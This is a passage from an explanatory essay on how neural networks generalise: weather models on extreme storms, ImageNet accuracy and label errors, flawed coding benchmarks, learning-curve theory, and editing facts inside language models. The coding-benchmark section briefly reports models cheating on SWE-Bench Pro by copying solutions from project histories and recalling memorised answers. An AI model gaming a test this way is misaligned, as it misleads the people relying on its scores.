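The impossible map was therefore a poor guide to what this network had learned, but the objection does not extend to all the taxi networks. In the network trained on shortest routes, which usually failed after a single detour, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections to the same standard. The rough coordinates that Liu and colleagues found for the orbit network also fit the view that something was missing.

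More generally, Vafa and colleagues prefer to test how a network handles new tasks, because an ordinary probe of its internals cannot show which of the readable quantities the network relies on. Beckmann and colleagues' edits largely answer this objection for the wandering-route network, but a correct map was not enough to make that network reliable. Over a quarter of the rides in the harsh detour test failed even with the artificial help.

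### Hurricanes missing from the training data

Weather forecasting raises the same question with real data. A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and uses the equations of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. A neural weather model learns from decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. It forecasts several days ahead by using each prediction as the input for the next, and can produce a forecast in minutes on a single chip.

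*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI weather model can forecast storms stronger than any it trained on. Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, range from Category 1 to Category 5 by wind speed. The researchers trained one version of a neural model called FourCastNet on all the data and another without storms of Category 3 or above. They then tested both on real Category 5 storms.

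The two versions forecast global weather about equally well, but the one trained without strong storms forecast the Category 5 storms as much weaker than they were. It had plenty of weaker storms to learn from, and the same physics governs both, but what it learned did not extend to stronger ones. The version trained on all the data had the same design, so the design alone cannot explain the failure.

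Other versions were trained without the strong storms from just one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions did show some skill in forecasting Category 5 storms in that basin, so they must have used what they learned from strong storms in other basins.

FourCastNet therefore generalised to a new place but not to a new strength. Both results would make sense if it had learned a pattern for how strong storms behave, which applies in any ocean but can only be learned from strong storms. Neither memorising particular Atlantic storms nor fully understanding the physics would explain both. This is close to Freeborn's patchwork of locally reliable pieces. Sun and colleagues found similar transfer in forecasts of Dubai's record rain in 2024, and they attribute the transfer to the models' training on heavy rain in other regions.

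The failure is also hard to detect in advance, because strong cyclones are so rare that leaving them out hardly changed the average score. Unusual movement can also cause errors, even when a storm's strength is not the problem. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that another neural model, Pangu-Weather, predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the few storms that turned suddenly.

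### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of record heat, cold and wind across the world. Neural models often beat physics-based ones on average, but the leading European physics-based model did better on these records. The neural models underestimated both how often records would be broken and by how much, especially for heat.

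Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that much of this gap comes from the type of forecast. Most neural models in such comparisons give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30 °C or 40 °C. A forecast of 40 °C has an expected squared error of (0² + 10²)/2 = 50, while a forecast of 35 °C has an error of 25. The model will therefore forecast 35 °C even if it has learned that 40 °C is just as likely as 30 °C. A single run of a physics-based model doesn't average the possible outcomes, so it will sometimes predict the record temperature.

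A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared two neural ensembles from Google, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with the European physics-based ensemble for temperatures on land throughout 2022. They defined a record as a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and time of day. To score the forecasts of records they used the Brier score, the average of

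(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. The "all days" column uses a related score for the whole range of temperatures.

| Forecast | Improvement over physics ensemble, all days | Improvement over physics ensemble, records | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | n/a | n/a | 39–45% |
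| Physics ensemble, statistically corrected | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

The improvements are for forecasts three days ahead, while the last column covers forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead. The neural models' advantage was no smaller when records were broken than on ordinary days. The statistical correction also removed most of the physics ensemble's misses, but partly by forecasting too many records.

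These results depend on what counts as the true temperature. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain about 620,000 and 800,000 local records, but only about 320,000 appear in both. On the reconstruction that Wessel and colleagues trust less, the physics ensemble did better in some comparisons. When tested against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the neural models again did better, with improvements of 7% to 19% on records. But even the neural ensembles missed half of the station records entirely, while the physics ensemble missed 62% to 63%.

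The study does not overturn the result from the withheld hurricanes. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a model could forecast it from what it learned about hotter places, just as FourCastNet transferred what it learned between oceans. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that neural models may still be unable to extrapolate beyond their training data. They studied only heat, in a single year, so the deficits that Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found for cold and wind may remain.

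Neural models have caught up with physics models in forecasting a cyclone's position, but not its strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two neural models on storms from 2025. For about 90% of the 41 storms that could be compared, WeatherNext 2 gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than the physics ensemble did. GenCast did so for 78%. Both also located the strongest winds better than the physics ensemble. But for the first several days they tended to forecast peak winds that were too weak, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average.

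Unlike the altered FourCastNet, these models trained on data that still included the strong storms, so a failure to extrapolate may not be the cause. Their main training dataset, a reconstruction of past weather called ERA5, itself underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. Google later fine-tuned both models on more detailed data with stronger winds, but the bias remained.

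## Image recognition and the price of each further gain in accuracy

Weather forecasters can list the rare events that worry them and check how well a model predicts each one, but people who build networks to recognise everyday objects have no such list. The longest record of how engineers have dealt with this comes from ImageNet, the larger of the two photograph collections in the random-label experiment. Its usual test set has 50,000 images.

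### ImageNet scores since 2012

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which a network's first choice matches the label. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured the first three figures in the table by rerunning published networks. The other three come from OpenCodePapers' *Image Classification on ImageNet*, a public leaderboard.

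| Date | Network | Top-1 accuracy | Gain over the row above, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 56.5% | n/a |
| 2015 | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 21.8 |
| 2018 | PNASNet | 82.9% | 4.6 |
| November 2019 | Noisy Student | 88.4% | 5.5 |
| March 2020 | Meta Pseudo Labels | 90.2% | 1.8 |
| May 2022 | CoCa | 91.0% | 0.8 |

Accuracy on ImageNet rose by about 7 points a year until 2015 and by 1.5 points a year over the next three years. Progress then sped up for a while, as engineers began to train networks on much larger outside collections of images before training them on ImageNet. After March 2020 the gain was about 0.4 points a year, although CoCa has more than four times as many weights as the earlier Meta Pseudo Labels. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* dates the slowdown slightly differently, reporting that accuracy had already reached 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1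 points in 2022. In 2026, Codesota's *ImageNet-1K* still ranked CoCa first, at 91%. Some of that standstill may be because fewer teams are trying to improve the score.

Ten years of work cut the top-1 error from 43.5% to 9.0%, which is about two-thirds of a nine. Top-5 accuracy, which accepts the right class anywhere among a network's five best guesses, improved much more. AlexNet's top-5 accuracy was 83.6%, according to Codesota's *Image Classification*, and by late 2021 the Florence network had reached 99.02%. That cuts the error by a factor of 17, or well over one nine. A network that often includes the right class among its five guesses but doesn't rank it first may be choosing between two reasonable labels, so the labels need checking.

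### How many of the mistakes are mistakes

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even if it shows a desk, a monitor and a mouse. Earlier audits found that about 20% of the test images have more than one valid label. If each of those images had two valid labels, a perfect recogniser that chose between them at random would score 90%. To score higher, a network has to learn which of several objects ImageNet's labellers tended to name, which has little to do with recognising them.

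Other labels are plainly wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used test sets for such labels. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used trained networks to find suspicious examples, where a network predicted a different label with high confidence. Five paid workers then reviewed each suspicious example, or a random sample of them in the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

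On ImageNet the workers rejected 2,916 labels, or 5.8% of the test set. For 1,428 of these images, a majority preferred the network's alternative. Another 597 showed both objects, 293 showed neither, and the workers could not agree on the remaining 598. Across the ten test sets, the label error rate averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a large collection of quick sketches. The true rates are probably higher, because nobody checked the examples that the networks had not flagged.

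Wrong labels hide progress near the top of the scale. If a share δ of the labels is wrong and a network's true error is e, its measured error is roughly

δ + (1 − δ)e,

assuming that its answers never match a wrong label. With δ = 5.8%, a network that improved from a true error of 4% to 0.4%, a full nine, would go from a measured 9.6% to 6.2%. On a leaderboard that would look like a gain of 3.4 points.

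Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting wrong labels left the overall ranking of ImageNet networks unchanged. But on the mislabelled images alone, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often and the corrected labels less often than smaller networks did. People mistake a tiger for a cheetah more often than for a CD player, and a large network can learn this pattern of human error from the training labels and generalise it to new photographs.

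### A closer look at 676 mistakes

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined every mistake that ViT-3B, a strong network with 3 billion weights, made on a large part of the test set. ViT-3B scored 89.5% on the original labels. An earlier team of experts had listed all the acceptable labels for 20,000 of the test images. ViT-3B was 96.3% accurate by those lists and made 676 mistakes.

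Five reviewers discussed the disputed cases. In one, the network had called a yellow car a taxi, and the reviewers confirmed this by identifying a bridge in the background and looking up what taxis look like in that city. In another, it had answered "bagel" for a picture of an unbaked bagel labelled "dough". The reviewers overturned 298 of the 676 mistakes because the network's answer was right or arguable, or because the label was faulty. That left 378 mistakes and an accuracy of 97.9%, so about four-fifths of the original 10.5% error was due to the labels.

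The reviewers judged 41% of the remaining mistakes to be "major", meaning obviously wrong to anyone who knows the classes, such as calling a piece of dough a jigsaw puzzle. They also sorted the mistakes by type:

| Type of mistake | Share of the 378 |
|---|---|
| Confusing two similar classes, such as two breeds of dog | 64.0% |
| Naming a similar class when the object has no class in ImageNet, such as "hamster" for a chinchilla | 14.3% |
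| Naming something that the surroundings suggest but the picture does not show | 13.8% |
| Missing an unusual example of a class | 7.9% |

Some mistakes of the third type came from shortcuts. The network classified a hammer standing upright outdoors as a shovel. The ten training images that it represented most similarly to the hammer image were all of shovels standing upright outdoors. The bird app that learned "sky means bird" would fail in the same way.

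These mistakes have no common cause that an engineer could remove. The researchers counted 481 confusions between pairs of classes, and most pairs came up only once or twice. The two most frequent pairs, one of them American chameleon and green lizard, came up five times each. Collecting enough data to eliminate both confusions would remove at most 10 of the 481, or 2%.

A newer network, Greedy Soups, corrected 209 of ViT-3B's mistakes but gave answers that counted as wrong on 170 images that ViT-3B had got right. The reviewers accepted or excused nearly half of its new answers, which left 249 mistakes and an accuracy of 98.6%. On 1,000 images that people had also labelled, both networks beat the best human expert, who scored 97.4%. The expert was slightly better on objects (99.0%, compared with 98.8% for Greedy Soups) but worse than the networks on plants and animals. A network can therefore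 be more accurate than an expert on average and still make mistakes that hardly any person would.

Better networks do not seem to fix the obvious mistakes first. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 images on which at least three of four strong networks had made a major mistake. Most older networks, as far back as AlexNet, got between 10 and 25 of these right, and CoCa, the record holder, got 42. Choosing images that particular networks had failed on makes other networks look better by comparison, but CoCa still got over a third of them wrong.

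Their audit also found a direct example of memorisation doing harm. The training data contained exact copies of 797 test images, each with a different label from the one in the test set. ResNet-50, an ordinary network, gave the test label for only 26.9% of these images. When the researchers retrained it without the copies, this rose to 40.2%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the 797 images make up only 1.6% of the test set.

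Later work supports the view that the original labels are no longer good enough to compare the best networks. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues note that the best networks exceed 95% accuracy on improved labels. They also automated the sorting of mistakes, which had required a panel of experts. Studies had disagreed about how well language models that also accept pictures classify images. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) traces the disagreement to test procedures, such as discarding an answer because its wording was not on the list of classes.

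### The same test with new photographs

Faulty labels make networks look less accurate than they are, but heavy use of one test set could have the opposite effect. For years, researchers had compared designs on the same 50,000 images and kept whatever scored highest. To see whether this had inflated the scores, Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images. They took photographs from the same website and period as the originals and gave paid workers the same instructions for checking them.

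Every network did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and PNASNet from 82.9% to 72.2%. The researchers split the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = effect of tuning to the old test + difference between the two sets of images + chance.

With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about 1 point at most. Tuning to the old test should have hurt the later networks most, since they came out of many more rounds of comparison. The results went the other way. The networks finished in almost the same order as before, and their scores followed the line

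new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old images therefore corresponded to a gain of 1.11 points on the new ones. The progress was real, and whatever the better networks had learned carried over to photographs nobody had tuned them on.

The remaining explanation is the images themselves. The researchers copied the original procedure closely, but their photographs were slightly harder, and they could recover the old scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidates. That small difference erased about five years of the networks' progress. The best network on CIFAR10 fell from 98.4% to 95.5% accuracy, a loss of almost half a nine, which nearly tripled its error. Bad labels don't explain the drop on ImageNet. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed 100 of ViT-3B's mistakes on the new images and judged 47 of them to be correct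 answers, about the same share as on the old images.

### Faulty questions in tests of coding

The same problem affects tests that companies used in 2026 to compare their newest models. One, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 faults reported in open-source software. A model reads each report and changes the code, and hidden tests check the change. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, much more slowly than before. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the questions caused the remaining failures.

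OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced programmers review each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole test. In one problem, the hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions, so a correct program that uses another name fails. A model that failed all the faulty problems and solved everything else would score about 84%, so the best models had little room left to improve.

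Some models did solve such problems, apparently because they had come across the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, it recalled which version of the software had introduced an option that the task description did not ask for. All the leading models OpenAI examined, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce original fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions. A higher score on this test could therefore come from better programming or from better recall of the training data.

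OpenAI advised developers to switch to a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of programmers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post based on an earlier independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

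The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is more than one would expect if 30% of them were impossible. Part of the explanation is that some of the broken tasks are too easy, because their tests accept incomplete fixes. Some models had also cheated by copying solutions from the projects' own change histories, which is why the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The rise from 23% is still far too large for faulty tasks alone to explain, but a difference of a few points between two models near 80% is very weak evidence that one is better.

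### Why each nine needs so much more data

After all the corrections, ViT-3B still made 378 real mistakes, spread over hundreds of kinds of confusion. Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) gives a simple model of why more data removes such mistakes slowly. In this model, every case belongs to one of infinitely many kinds, and the learner only memorises, so it answers correctly only on kinds it has already seen, much like the memorising learner in Feldman's theory.

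Suppose that the k-th most common kind has probability

p_k = C k^−(1+α),

where C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number α is greater than zero, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Many real collections, such as the words in a text, roughly follow a pattern like this. After n random examples, the chance that kind k has not appeared is (1 − p_k)ⁿ. The expected error is the chance that the next case is of a kind that has not appeared:

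error = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)ⁿ.

The rest of the derivation takes three steps.

1. The factor (1 − p_k)ⁿ is close to e^(−n p_k). It is near 0 for kinds much more common than one in n, which the learner has almost certainly seen, and near 1 for kinds much rarer than that. The boundary is the kind K whose probability is 1/n. Solving C K^−(1+α) = 1/n gives K = (Cn)^(1/(1+α)), which is roughly the number of kinds the learner knows.
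2. The error is then roughly the total probability of all the kinds beyond K. Replacing the sum with an integral gives (C/α) K^−α.
3. Putting in the value of K from the first step gives an error proportional to n^−β, with β = α/(1 + α).

To cut the error tenfold, n^−β must become ten times smaller, so the learner needs 10^(1/β) times as much data.

| α | β | Data for half the error | Data for one more nine | Data for two more nines |
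|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.54 | 0.35 | 7 times | 720 times | 520,000 times |
| 0.33 | 0.25 | 16 times | 10,000 times | 100 million times |

Suppose a network had a 10% error rate after training on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, and its error then fell as in the middle row. It would need about 920 million images to reach 99% accuracy and about 660 billion to reach 99.9%.

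In this model, most of that data consists of repeats. A new example teaches the learner something only if it belongs to a kind that has not appeared before, and the chance of that equals the current error rate. One new example in ten is useful at 90% accuracy, but only one in a thousand at 99.9%.

In experiments on images, text and mathematics, error has often followed a power law, typically with β well below 0.5. Standard theories of learners with a fixed, limited number of adjustable quantities predict 0.5 or 1, so Hutter suggests that real data must keep containing something new however much of it one collects. But a power law does not prove that a network memorises. Approximating a smooth curve with more and more pieces also produces a power law, though in the size of the network rather than the amount of data. Hutter's result also depends on the long tail of rare kinds. With only a fixed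 number of equally common kinds, the error would fall exponentially, and the last gains in accuracy would take little extra data. Hutter calls his model a toy and says there is no indication yet that its results transfer to more realistic learners.

Like Feldman's theorem, the model assumes that knowing one kind never helps with another, so the formula describes what greater accuracy requires when there is no transferable principle to learn.

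### How often a network has seen a tropical kingbird

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how a real network's performance on a thing depends on how often that thing occurs in its training data. They studied networks trained on captioned pictures from the web. Ten were versions of CLIP, which matches pictures with descriptions, and 24 were models that generate pictures from text. CLIP can sort pictures into classes without any training examples made for that task, which people often call "zero-shot" recognition, but its web data may have contained many pictures of those classes.

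The researchers listed 4,029 concepts from 27 test collections, from objects such as a goldfish to activities such as brushing teeth. They then counted the pictures containing each concept in five training datasets of 3 million to 400 million pictures. A picture counted only if a word search found the concept in the caption and an image-tagging network found it in the picture.

Whichever network, dataset or task they looked at, average performance followed the same log-linear relation,

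performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training pictures that show the concept),

where a and b differ from case to case. If b were 10 points, for example, going from 100 pictures of a concept to 1,000 would add 10 points, and the next 10 points would take 9,000 more pictures.

The researchers checked whether networks do better on common concepts only because the training data also contain near-copies of the test pictures for those concepts. They removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures from a dataset of 200 million and examined networks trained on the rest. Performance fell, but the log-linear relation remained. Parashar and colleagues, working at the same time, also found that CLIP does worse on concepts that are rare in its data. Earlier studies had reported that language models' performance on factual questions and arithmetic also depends on frequency.

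The relation is an average over groups of concepts, so an individual concept may be far from the line. It is also a correlation, and rare concepts may be harder for other reasons. A wormsnake, for example, looks much like other small snakes, and more pictures would not change that. Accuracy cannot rise above 100%, so the line must eventually level off. In some of the plots, accuracy already dips slightly for the most common concepts.

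In these results, performance on a concept was still rising after thousands of examples, whereas in Hutter's model a single example is enough to learn a kind. More than two-thirds of the concepts made up a negligible part of every dataset. Collecting another dataset from the web would not help much, because the same concepts tend to be rare in all such datasets. The correlation between concept frequencies in any two of the four datasets compared was between 0.63 and 0.97.

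The researchers also gathered 130,000 test pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird. On this test, called "Let It Wag!", 40 versions of CLIP scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for the most capable versions, among which each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts. So larger networks do learn more from the few examples they have, and the number of examples needed to learn a rare concept is not fixed.

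### Ways round the formula

If most new examples are repeats, one remedy is to skip them. Sorscher and colleagues argued in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) that engineers could make error fall faster than the power law by ranking training examples by value and discarding the least useful. In theory, with a good enough ranking, error could fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. In their experiments, error fell faster than a power law on CIFAR10, on photographs of house numbers and on ImageNet. They also compared ten ways of ranking examples on ImageNet and developed one that takes little compute, needs no labels and works about as well as the best methods that use them.

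In Hutter's model, a learner that trained on exactly one example of each kind, starting with the most common, would know n kinds after n examples, and its error would fall as n^−α. One more nine would then take 10^(1/α) times as many examples instead of 10^(1/β). Since 1/β = 1 + 1/α, the multiplier for each nine is ten times smaller. With β = 0.35, it would be 72 instead of 720. Selecting examples this way makes labelling and training cheaper, but somebody still has to find them among the repeats, and selection can't supply a rare case that nobody has photographed.

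*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) disputes even the more limited benefit. It finds that methods that score each example and keep the best ones generally fail when they keep 30% of the data or less, and performance drops sharply. Selection would have to work in that range to beat the power law. According to both papers, a good enough ranking would help, but it is unclear what it would have to measure.

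Engineers can also look for rare cases to add to the training data. That can work when they know what is missing, as with the strong storms withheld from FourCastNet. It works badly when the failures are spread across as many pairs of classes as ViT-3B's, because engineers would have to commission photographs for hundreds of pairs to remove a few hundred mistakes. They would also be unlikely to think of some cases, such as a hammer standing upright in a garden, before the network got them wrong.

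Synthetic data, or computer-generated examples, would let engineers choose how common each kind is. Udandarao and colleagues tested models trained on 30 million artificial pictures with artificial captions and found the same log-linear relation. Artificial pictures can therefore replace real ones to some extent, but a network seems to need just as steep an increase in their number for each gain in accuracy. The researchers also asked three image generators for rare concepts. The results included the wrong birds for the chuck-will's-widow, a North American nightjar, and failures to draw an ocarina, a small wind instrument. Training on such pictures would mislead a network about the rare cases for which it most needs examples. Generators have improved since 2024, and programs that calculate examples from known rules, as with sums, do not have this problem.

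The most effective way round the formula is to learn a rule that covers many rare cases at once, as the modular-addition network did. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes a general model of this kind of learning. Its data come from rules applied level by level, much as a sentence breaks down into phrases and the phrases into words. With v symbols, m ways of expanding each symbol and L levels, the error stays high at first and then drops steeply once the number of examples reaches about

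v × m^L.

Experiments with deep image networks confirmed this. For example, if there are 8 symbols, each splits into two in one of 4 ways, and there are 3 levels, the formula gives 8 × 4³ = 512 examples. A learner that could only memorise would have to see nearly all of the possible inputs, which number 8 × 4⁷, or about 131,000, because building one input takes seven splits.

Photographs have some structure of this sort, since many objects share the same parts. That may be one reason networks recognise so many photographs they have never seen. But some of the rules may be rare. Training will include few examples of a rule that applies to one photograph in a million, and if there are many such rules, the arithmetic of the long tail applies to them as it did to the separate kinds.

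## Correcting one wrong answer inside a trained network

When engineers find a rare case that a network gets wrong, they may want to correct that one answer without gathering data for the whole long tail. Suppose a language model answers that Lionel Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain, which was true until he moved to Inter Miami in 2023. In a database, someone could change the club in Messi's record without altering any other record. If the database derives a player's league from his club, the league would change too.

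The weights that produce a language model's answer about Messi's club also help to produce answers about other things, so engineers cannot correct the answer by changing a single record. They can edit some of those weights directly, fine-tune the model on the corrected fact, or replace the model with a newly trained one.

### Rewriting a fact in the weights

Researchers have to find a fact in a network before they can edit it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran the model on the start of that sentence and saved the internal numbers it computed. Next they added random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle", which usually makes the answer wrong. Finally, they kept the noise but restored the saved numbers one location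 at a time, to see which ones brought "Seattle" back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one middle layer at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect came from the feed-forward part of the layers, which processes each token separately, and little came from attention.

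Meng and colleagues then treated the weights W in one feed-forward layer as a store of pairs. The internal numbers for a subject form a list k, called the key, and the layer turns it into another list, the value v = Wk, which carries facts about the subject. Their editing method, ROME, has three steps:

1. Run the model on short random texts that end with the subject's name, and average the resulting keys to get k\*.
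2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer but barely changes how it continues a phrase such as "Messi is a".
3. Replace W with

W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*),

where C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text.

With the new weights, k\* gives exactly v\*. But the value for any other key k also shifts, by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

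If we ignore C and set k\* to (1, 0), the key (0, 1) doesn't overlap with k\*, so its value stays the same. The key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps by 0.6, so its value moves by 60% of the correction meant for Messi. Unlike database keys, these keys can match partially. If each key is a list of n numbers, at most n keys can have no overlap with one another, and a large model stores many more facts than that. ROME uses C to keep the total disturbance small, but it cannot eliminate it. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes two ways in which an edit spreads: to other facts about the same subject, and to seemingly unrelated facts with similar internal representations.

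Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts, which the model could not already have learned. After 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the question. They also asked about similar subjects for which the old answer was correct. There, the old answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the facts just as reliably, but the old answer was then more probable for only 40.4% of the similar subjects.

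However, an edit works in only one direction. Changing the city the model gives for the Space Needle does not change the famous landmark it gives for Seattle. Changing the landmark takes a second edit.

### Facts that should change with the edit

If Messi moves to Inter Miami, he also changes leagues and probably countries, but his mother is the same person. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a test of whether an edited model gets such consequences right. One example gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

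| What the test checks | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Prince is a sibling of Carminowe |
| Facts about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Indirect descriptions of the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Other names for the subject | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson |
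| Other right answers | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother has not changed |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions that relied on facts the model already knew. Even so, ROME and two other editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% on these questions. The methods did worse on popular subjects, which have more related facts. After ROME edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, 53.8% of the logical consequences followed for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones.

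The edits rarely left the related answers unchanged. Among 200 failures after ROME edits to the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, the model gave its old answer about a fifth of the time. Otherwise it gave a new wrong answer, wrote something unrelated, or responded that the answer was unknown.

A much simpler method did best. It left the weights alone and put the new fact at the start of the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 percentage points. The model could therefore work out many of the consequences when the prompt contained the fact. The poor scores after editing suggest that the edit changed an answer without making the new fact available to the rules linking siblings, clubs and leagues. They don't prove that the model lacks those rules.

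Newer methods do better on these tests, but still not well enough to rely on. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 839 edits about popular subjects to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, in groups of ten. Their method, JNO, plans the changes to related facts together and declines edits that look risky.

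| Method | Edits that worked | Logical consequences that followed | Score for keeping other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (2022) | 96.3% | 53.8% | 36.1% |
| MEMIT (2023) | 95.2% | 58.3% | 43.5% |
| AlphaEdit (2025) | 99.2% | 60.5% | 55.7% |
| SAKE (2025) | 99.1% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| JNO (2026) | 96.2% | 72.1% | 72.4% |

These scores overstate how well the methods work, because Huang and colleagues gave each method a list of related facts to change along with the main one. An engineer correcting Messi's club would have to write that list first. In a separate analysis of five methods on GPT-J, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did. The model's answers went from right to wrong on 64.7% of nearby facts that should have stayed the same.

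Even the success rates for the edits themselves may be overstated. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual scoring method feeds the model the correct answer while testing it. If the answer is "Inter Miami", the model may get credit for predicting "Miami" after the test has supplied "Inter", even if it would have begun its own answer with "Paris".

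### What happens after thousands of edits

Facts keep going out of date, so an engineer who edits one will soon have to edit others, and the damage can accumulate. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared making edits one after another with making them all at once. On Llama 3, AlphaEdit and MEMIT (a successor to ROME that can edit many facts together) both failed after 2,000 consecutive edits. The edits stopped working, and the model lost much of its general language ability. Editing in a single batch still worked with 10,000 facts.

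A batch method looks for one change Δ to the original weights W₀ that minimises

λ₁‖(W₀ + Δ)K − V‖² + λ₂‖(W₀ + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖².

K and V contain the keys and values of all the corrected facts, K₀ and V₀ contain those of the facts to preserve, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two sets of facts. The usual methods instead correct one fact at a time, adding each change to weights that earlier edits have altered. Liu and colleagues proved that the upper limit on the size of the weights then grows in proportion to the number of edits, or with the logarithm of that number if the method takes earlier edits into account. The limit does not grow with batch editing.

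The upper limit matches the order in which the methods fail, but it can't show that growing weights cause the collapse. The researchers also derived a way to apply edits one at a time that, apart from rounding errors, gives the same weights after each edit as applying all the edits so far in one batch.

Engineers may not notice the damage if they test only the edited facts. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 consecutive edits with five combinations of model and method. In three of the combinations, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell to chance level even though every edit still counted as successful.

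A gentler method left the exam score unchanged but made the model less selective about which documents to follow. Anand measured how strongly the model favoured its remembered answer over a different one in a document it had just received. This preference normally varies from fact to fact, but after the edits it varied 36% less, even for facts that nobody had edited.

Some editing methods can make many changes without causing the model to collapse. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that, with edits written as free text, two rival methods reduced a model's scores on three language tests to near zero after 100 edits, and a third did so by 500, while the paper's own method kept the scores close to their original level. In *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), three methods largely preserved Llama 3's performance on five such tests for up to 30,000 edits. These tests measure basic skills, such as judging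 whether a sentence is positive or grammatical, so a model could pass them and still have the problem that Anand found, or get the consequences of an edit wrong.

### Fine-tuning on the corrected fact

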